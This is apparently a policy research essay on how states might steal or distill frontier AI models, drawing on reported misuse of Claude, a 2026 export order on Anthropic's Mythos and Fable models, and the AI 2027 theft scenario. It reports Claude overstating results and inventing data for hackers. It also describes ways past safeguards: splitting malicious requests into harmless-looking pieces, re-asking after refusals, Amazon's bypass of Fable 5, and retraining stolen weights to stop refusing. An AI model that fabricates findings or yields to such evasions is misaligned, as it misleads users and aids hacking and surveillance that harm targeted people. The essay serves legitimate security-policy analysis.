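Distillation is cheap. *So you want to steal a model?*, a blog post by zeetwii, puts the cost of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February at $3.2 million, assuming 8,000 tokens per exchange at $25 per million tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $30 million, though resellers charge much less than the official price. A large distillation campaign can therefore cost more than a standard state operation on RAND's scale, but its outcome is far more certain.

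Alibaba's exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens under zeetwii's assumption. At four bytes per token, that is 4.8 terabytes, more than twice the size of the hypothetical 2-terabyte model, but the exchanges still wouldn't contain the model's weights.

| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to $10 million or $1 billion, depending on the defences | Perhaps $3 million to $30 million for the answers, plus the cost of training a student |
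| Quality | Identical to the original | Close in some skills, well short in others |
| Models within reach | Any, including unreleased ones | Only those the distiller can query |
| Secrecy | Possibly complete | Poor, because the developer sees the requests |
| Deniability | Little, once somebody proves it | Good, because the technique is common and the law unclear |

A weight thief might go undetected for years but, unlike a distiller, couldn't pass the theft off as ordinary business if caught. Anthropic could watch the distillers at work, yet *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October the US government hadn't put any of them on its main trade blacklist over distillation. That same month it imposed sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up over a much smaller quantity of stolen documents.

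A state could combine theft with distillation by keeping the stolen weights on a closed network, using them as a private teacher, and letting its companies sell only the student models. It would need no fraudulent accounts, and it could read the teacher's hidden reasoning and the exact probability of every word. A data centre producing a million tokens a second would match Alibaba's estimated 1.2 trillion in two weeks. The students would be unlikely to know a passphrase that never came up in their training, and any resemblance to the original would look like the distillation that is already widely suspected. This is probably the most sensible way to use stolen weights commercially, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

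Weight theft would also expose models that ordinary distillation can't reach. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. A company that wants to copy such a model can't buy its answers unless it gets into an approved customer's account or somebody steals the weights.

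## What state-linked users did with Claude

Chinese AI companies used Claude against Anthropic's rules. So did police units, intelligence contractors and weapons researchers in China, as well as hackers and propagandists working for Russia, Iran and other states. Nobody has publicly caught a state using stolen weights, so how these groups used Claude is the best available guide to what states would do with them. Most of the evidence comes from two Anthropic reports, published in November 2025 and September 2026.

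### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs by itself, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

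Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in and a person spent two to ten minutes. The estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests to Claude, so it probably leaves out what the hackers did elsewhere, including building the system that divided each attack into small tasks.

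Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. But the campaign seems to have been useful, because there are signs that the group passed its access to some victims to other teams.

Outside researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that help others look for the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic had published none and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint about missing details. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*,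 the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which published such models.

The complaint about evidence is fair. It matters most for the attribution, which Anthropic made with "high confidence" but without showing the basis for it. The account of Claude's errors is easier to believe because it makes Anthropic's product look worse.

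Lawfare replied to the sceptics that the hackers' innovation was their framework, not any particular tool or model. If so, the group could have used another capable model instead of Claude, which would make stealing Claude less necessary.

### Hackers from Russia, China and Iran

The evidence from 2026 is fuller. In September, Anthropic described dozens of operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it published indicators for many of them.

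The most successful state hackers in the report were Russian. Anthropic connects them with Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments consider part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic gives no confidence level for this link, but Microsoft had described part of the same activity in July. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude at every stage. They took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

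A Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. It used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one automated search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Anthropic calls this espionage but names no state sponsor. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic says all the victims of the group's hands-on break-ins were in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation and hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian records. The group may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

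The three Iranian cases were less advanced. One user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another used public photographs, ship transponder data and similar sources to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. A third used Claude to develop and test malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, but not to run live attacks. Anthropic ties all three users to Iran but doesn't name an agency.

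### Surveillance and propaganda

Most of the other state-linked users wanted help with watching people or influencing them. The table gives Anthropic's account of ten such operations.

| Country | Task | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) | Conversations with targets; no reported recruit |
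| China | Compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A government-aligned intelligence operation (no level given) | Routine production, with daily digests |
| China | Track petitioners at home and activists abroad | Users tied to local police and state security (no level given) | Daily reports, and a list of ten people for "control" |
| China | Brief officials on dissidents and foreign media | A government contractor (medium confidence) | An automated system handling 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
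| Iran | Build tools to identify and monitor Iranians | Two units tied to paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | At least one tool in use, a browser add-on that collected identities |
| Mali | Build a national phone surveillance platform | Probably a consultant to the state intelligence service | In operation, covering about 25 million SIM cards |
| Russia | Produce pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A state-directed operation with links to foreign intelligence | Daily radio broadcasts |
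| Russia | Write articles and scripts for state media | Four users supplying state outlets (high confidence) | Published and broadcast |
| Iran | Plan propaganda campaigns and disguise their source | Users at three named state institutions | Spread by channels close to the Revolutionary Guards |
| United Arab Emirates | Discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | Government officials (high confidence) | About 300 fake accounts; effect on the UN unknown |

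In most of these cases Claude did work that a government would otherwise have paid people to do. China's religious-affairs operation once employed several teams of analysts, but now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month. The user who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. One Chinese state security bureau turned its routine into a manual so that other staff could follow it. These users were using Claude for their actual work, whereas the military researchers who wrote papers about Llama were mostly experimenting.

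The work could have serious consequences for the people concerned. The same Chinese bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In Mali, the consultant had Claude remove a court-order check from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number.

Propaganda was less effective. Much of what Anthropic found, including material from private firms and political movements, drew little or no genuine attention. One Telegram post that a former editor at Russia's Sputnik wrote with Claude got about 2,000 views. The operations that reached the most people already had a radio station or a television channel, so a better model would improve a propagandist's articles but wouldn't provide an audience for them.

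### Weapons research

The clearest evidence on weapons comes from six cases in the same report: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had the expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly to write software and documents.

One Chinese user built software for attacking air defences. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked radars, missile sites and command posts as targets, and planned how to jam them over several days. The user made 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic considers the user a defence researcher and found links to several Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, where two of the researchers behind ChatBIT worked. The software ran simulated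 campaigns, and Anthropic doesn't report that any military unit used it.

Another Chinese user worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes. With Claude's help, the user wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, some of the software, and a specification for the part that aims and times the interceptor. The documents were meant to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. Anthropic thinks the user was connected with such a company and hoped to supply the Chinese navy, but it couldn't identify the person or the company. The project was still mostly on paper.

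In the third Chinese case, the editor of an internal defence publication led a three-person team studying foreign microwave weapons, which can disable drones. The editor used Claude to compile public sources into a 23-page report for senior leaders and to look for suppliers of one weapon's components. Anthropic judged the work good enough for a state intelligence service but didn't say which organisation the editor worked for.

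The state connection is uncertain in both Russian cases. In one, a group of freelancers used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They said they had money from the Defence Ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this and doesn't consider them a state entity. In the other case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was trying to buy restricted European equipment through China. Some of the orders cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers.

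The work in Yemen got furthest. A group in the north, most of which the Houthi movement controls, was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Anthropic doesn't name the Houthis or any other organisation. The group used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing software, one doing research and one checking the results. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

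This directly supports the half of the fourth link about military and intelligence use. People working for or linked to several states used a frontier company's model for weapons work as soon as they could get access to it. None of the six projects is known to have put a weapon into service with Claude's help, though Anthropic's bans may be part of the reason.

### One company's view

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". It separately reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even state institutions that evade Anthropic's restrictions often use Claude for the same things as universities in permitted countries.

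The company also sees only its own users. An intelligence service that relied on GPT, DeepSeek or a model it ran itself wouldn't appear in these reports, and neither would a government that used Claude legally under contract. That partly explains why China, Russia and Iran dominate the list. Careless users are also easier to identify, so the most careful services may be missing from the record. The Iranian propagandists, for example, used foreign phone numbers to hide their location, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

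These users had Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The record therefore shows how states use good models that are openly on sale, but not how they would use the restricted models they would have most reason to steal.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. If Chen sees the models this way, he has a reason to want copies, if only to learn what they can find in China's own networks. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* predicts that China will target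 American companies' unreleased models and use them to improve its military and hacking capabilities.

### Refusals, bans and exposure

When a state uses Claude through an account, the model may refuse requests, the company may close the account, and its staff may find out what the state is doing.

Refusals hindered users but seldom stopped a determined one. Claude refused a request to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which was intended to make the security forces act against them. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer. But that developer got further by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces, and a Chinese user asked again after a refusal and got Claude to suggest whom the police should "control".

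Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but new accounts are easy to get. In May 2026, the company shut down a platform that gave virus researchers in restricted countries access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

Exposure is a more serious problem for an intelligence service. By using Claude, these services revealed to a company in an adversary's country whom they were watching and what they wanted to know. Through these accounts, the American company learned a Russian hacker's alias, the contents of a Chinese state security bureau's manual and the names of the Emirati officials who were supposed to receive an operation's results. It shared what it found with governments and other companies.

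Just Security argues that the 2025 campaign was discovered and stopped only because the hackers used a proprietary model whose developer could see their activity. An intelligence service that held the weights could keep its questions and stolen documents on its own network. It could also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer could not cut off its access.

Open-weight models offer the same privacy as stolen ones, so the incentive to steal comes from wanting both privacy and the best available ability. Many of the state-linked users in Anthropic's report apparently wanted the extra ability, since they evaded the company's restrictions when they could have downloaded a free model. But some may have found Claude easier to use, or cheap to buy from a reseller.

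Two of these users worked with both Claude and privately run models. Mali's surveillance platform runs on local models inside the country. The consultant used Claude to help build the software, but not to write the files on individual people. The Chinese air-defence researcher connected a model on an internal network to software that Claude had helped write. In both cases, the user had Claude, the better model, for the engineering and a private model that could handle the sensitive data. With stolen weights, a service could use the better model for both tasks.

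The Malian case also shows that banning a user has little effect once the work is finished. The platform kept running after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

### Attacks with privately run models

Kang Lee, a deputy director at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, thinks that such privacy is already changing espionage. In *Dark models* (2026), Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Claude or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products. Victims and investigators therefore go without the developer's account of the attack, which they had in the 2025 campaign.

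Lee's first example is an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026. According to the Israeli security company Dream, up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream couldn't tell which model the agents used. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed AI-assisted attacks from overseas and said the agencies concerned had "handled" them. The ministry didn't name a culprit.

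Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* cautions that the case against China depends on Dream alone. Dream cites the attackers' messages to one another, which were in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China but not Taiwan), and their choice of targets, which fits China's known interests. This evidence makes a Chinese attacker likely but doesn't identify an agency. Anthropic had more direct evidence in the 2025 campaign because it could examine the accounts and requests.

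Lee's second example comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and malware development. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the groups may also have had more staff or more orders.

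How the hackers used DeepSeek also matters, because DeepSeek can see requests sent to its online service. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, a Chinese hacker's requests could also have reached an American company's computers. Hackers can avoid this exposure only by running a model on their own machines.

CybersecAsia describes a hacker, whom it doesn't tie to a state, who first tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models. The models blocked the requests, and the hacker's account was banned. The hacker then switched to DeepSeek, a free model that was good enough for the job, and used it through a free agent program to target more than 460 systems, breaking into at least three organisations.

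Other groups use AI in ways that their victims may never notice. Lawfare contrasts the "error-prone and noisy" 2025 campaign with that of SilkParasite, an espionage group that uses AI to develop and maintain its own hacking tools, so its victims see only the finished tools.

Lee probably overstates how much investigators lose, though. They were tracing hackers through servers, domain names and reused tools long before any AI company could help them. Lee's own third example is a Chinese contractor group that worked from 2018 to 2026 for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The US Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026. Human programmers wrote the group's scanning system, and American investigators found it without a report from any AI developer. But finding it took them years, while Anthropic mapped the 2025 campaign in ten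 days.

The best evidence that state-linked hackers already run their own models comes from Google. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found China-linked hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, which keeps their requests away from commercial services that might monitor them. One group that Google has tracked since 2023 also targeted private AI research in North America. The Chinese embassy rejected the allegations.

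These hackers have therefore solved the third link's problem on a small scale by running capable models on other people's chips. They can leave a free model on a victim's network because they lose nothing if somebody finds it. A service that left stolen frontier weights there would risk revealing the theft and giving a copy to whoever found them, so it would need to run the weights on computers it controlled.

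## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

When Anthropic caught state-linked hackers using Claude, it closed their accounts. In June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction, ordering Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government's stated fear was that the models would reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the models' weights, so the episode mainly shows what a government can do while a model is still on its developer's computers.

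### A restricted model and its first intruders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it too dangerous for public release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says the worry was more that Mythos could turn unknown software flaws into working attacks by itself, perhaps within minutes, than that it could find them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

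*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly guessed where to find the model, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later the group still had access, but it hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

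David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the same article, concluded that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China already had, but this is a guess. His stronger point is that thousands of people at the 50 approved organisations probably had access, so a spy had far more than 50 possible ways in. Each of these would have given the spy only the model's answers, not its weights.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It made Mythos 5 available to a small number of trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. The US government had helped test those safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters' Karen Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

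### Three days on sale

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) uses several news reports to reconstruct what happened next. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. In a series of calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says Amodei refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic says the company got 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing before about a national security threat.

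Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

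Lutnick eased the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June he allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) says the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

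Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power to test them.

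### What the government was afraid of

The best-documented reason for the order is the least specific one. Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. His warning closely follows the wording of the export regulation he was using. Bloomberg News also saw the letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were needed, and Anthropic complained of the same omission in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 18 June, two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the finding, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

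Sacks and Anthropic agree that the bypass prompted the order, but they disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the dispute, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly took its side. If its tests are right, the bypass gave a foreign spy nothing that other models couldn't provide. Officials may have worried less about this bypass than about a more complete one later, since anybody who got fully past Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

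S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the order hadn't needed approval from other departments.

An unnamed official gave another reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, saying the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The controls lasted 18 days, which is consistent with this account.

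The report of Chinese access has the least support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass and the export controls. Nolan's version, in which the group had used Amazon's bypass, goes beyond what Semafor reported.

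Neither Sacks's account nor S&P Global's report of Kessler's testimony mentions a Chinese group, and the White House didn't answer Semafor. The dispute ended with a filter for one technique on Fable 5, which would do nothing about a group that had reached Mythos through, say, a partner's account. That is slight evidence against the suspicion, but it may still be true, because the government could have dealt with such a group separately and quietly. The suspected access might allow distillation but wouldn't provide the weights.

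### Why the order worked, and why it couldn't recall a stolen copy

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers could use it only through their accounts, and the model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. The government needed the cooperation of only one company, which was subject to American law.

An export order would not work on stolen weights, because Washington would have nobody it could compel to obey. The thief's data centre would be in another country, the model would run without contacting Anthropic, and an intelligence service would not apply for an export licence. Washington could impose sanctions, restrict the thief's supply of chips or try to sabotage its machines, but these measures are all slower and less certain than a letter to Anthropic, and none would delete the copies.

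An order like this one could help a thief. If a foreign service had stolen Mythos 5 on 10 June, it could have kept using the model to look for flaws in American networks from 12 to 26 June, while the organisations defending those networks had lost access to it. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick objected that he had taken the best tools away from defenders, and that objection would be much stronger after a real theft. A government that believed a rival had the weights should probably get the model to as many trusted defenders as it could.

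The part of the order most relevant to theft was the ban on access by Anthropic's foreign employees. Keeping them away from the model would leave foreign services fewer employees to bribe or pressure, but it would also remove many of the people who build it. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in an earlier article, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that all the major laboratories rely on foreign researchers, so such a general rule might make it illegal for them to develop frontier models. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks.

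### From a rule about weights to a letter about access

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration had already issued a rule covering weights themselves, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination. It did not cover open-weight models.

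A rule like this governs lawful transfers, such as an American company installing its model in a foreign data centre. It could reduce theft indirectly, because fewer sites would hold the model's weights, but it couldn't stop a thief already willing to break the law.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Department didn't take the formal steps to rescind the rule, though people often treat the announcement as the end of it. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the rule was still legally in force a year later. On 12 May 2026 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, decided that the policy of not enforcing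 the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

So the rule on weights remained formally in place but unenforced, and the administration relied on other tools. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that this was the current framework. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it, which makes the framework much less voluntary than it appears.

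The bureau restricted Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It also raises several objections. The Diffusion Rule controlled weights, whereas the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software isn't an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. And the bureau had never before used a regulation aimed at countries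 such as China and Russia to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

### Governments that wanted Mythos

The US government supplied the best evidence of how much a state values a model like Mythos. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it off for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Yet by April the NSA, part of the same department, was using Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile negotiating wider federal use.

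TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes what was apparently defensive use at first, with the NSA using Mythos on its own systems and then testing Microsoft's for flaws. The Financial Times later reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to guide its use and adapt the model. TechSpot's summary of the Financial Times story says it is unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live attack. A person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would help with breaking into networks in China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny any of this.

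All of these accounts depend on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another, and an agency would hardly ignore its own department's blacklist for a tool it could easily do without. They strongly support the military and intelligence half of the fourth link, because one of the world's most capable services reportedly turned to offensive uses within months of getting access. They are also relevant to the third link, because the NSA had help from the developer's engineers, and a thief would have to do that work alone.

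America's allies got much less access. Britain's equivalents of the NSA said they had access through the AI Security Institute, but Just Security found that other European allies were sidelined and wondered why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. The administration reportedly resisted a plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing, though Anthropic eventually extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

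European politicians concluded from the June order that their countries needed AI they controlled. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Nobody suggested stealing a model, but the order gave even friendly governments a reason to want weights of their own that Washington could not switch off. Some will build models or download free ones, but neither would give them Mythos.

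China couldn't get Mythos. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* relays an August report, based on unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing feared the model could be used as an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for normal purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was preparing countermeasures. The August report is consistent with the public warning from Chen Yixin, China's spy chief. Just Security expected Chinese companies to try to keep up with American ones by distillation "or any other means available to them".

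## The AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals a model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of AI progress in which China steals the best American model in February 2027. It describes in detail how the theft happens and what follows. The forecasters, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

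Writing the AI 2027 scenario meant deciding which states would succeed in stealing the weights, what they would do with them and how much the weights would help them. In it, only China gets a copy. Because the scenario is a story, it isn't evidence that this will happen.

### One chance to steal

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes the company's research on algorithms 50 percent faster. By the middle of the year, OpenBrain has reached SL3 on RAND's security scale. China is about six months behind and has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. It starts to merge its companies' research and builds an enormous data centre at a nuclear power station.

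Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders could take Agent-1 now and speed up their research by nearly 50 percent, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. They decide to wait. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use, but China steals it the next month.

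China's decision to wait for a better model makes sense only if it has a single chance to steal one. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard. In that case, China should have stolen Agent-1 as well.

In the scenario, China gets only one chance partly because the theft is detected. An AI agent that monitors network traffic spots the transfer, and the White House soon knows. *Security Forecast*, the scenario's security supplement (Dean, 2025), reports a poll of ten people at a forecasting session, who put the chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month at 47 percent. Dean adjusted this upwards for the scenario. If nobody noticed the theft, the United States wouldn't retaliate, OpenBrain wouldn't tighten its security, and China could return to steal Agent-3.

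At an earlier workshop in Berkeley, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, though they also know more about the defences. The question was about one theft by one state, so the answers are relevant only to the first step of the claim, the initial theft.

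Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, because it started too late and hadn't placed its spies well. It regularly steals algorithmic secrets but has no major AI project that could use them. America's closest intelligence allies wait until August for limited access to a later model, and they get accounts rather than the weights. So even forecasters who expect theft didn't think every capable service would end up with a copy, though they may also have limited the number of actors to keep the story simple.

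### Stealing a model to build the next one

Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, and thousands of copies can work at once, so it would be a formidable weapon. But DeepCent uses it mainly for AI research, a third use besides the products and weapons in the original claim. AI 2027 treats this use as the most important of the three.

By August 2027, DeepCent has the stolen model running and has trained it further. The company still works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent has also lost its last spy, so it will have to train its own models from then on.

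China has cut its lag from six months to two, but it is further behind in algorithmic progress than it was before. OpenBrain's AI researchers are by then speeding up the company's algorithmic progress 25 times, so a two-month lag equals about four years of progress at the ordinary rate.

A real Chinese government might not use the weights as the scenario describes. Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China seems to have a different goal from American companies, which he said want AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, whatever it costs (Lohn 2026). He expects a theft to help China by strengthening its industry and undercutting American markets and influence. If he is right, the scenario attributes an American goal to China, and the commercial half of the claim deserves more weight than the scenario gives it.

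The US government first adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but by then China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into the new centre, which is cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, the US has tightened restrictions on chip exports again, the Pentagon is drawing up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and a few diplomats are considering what an arms-control treaty might look like.

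### How 2026 compared

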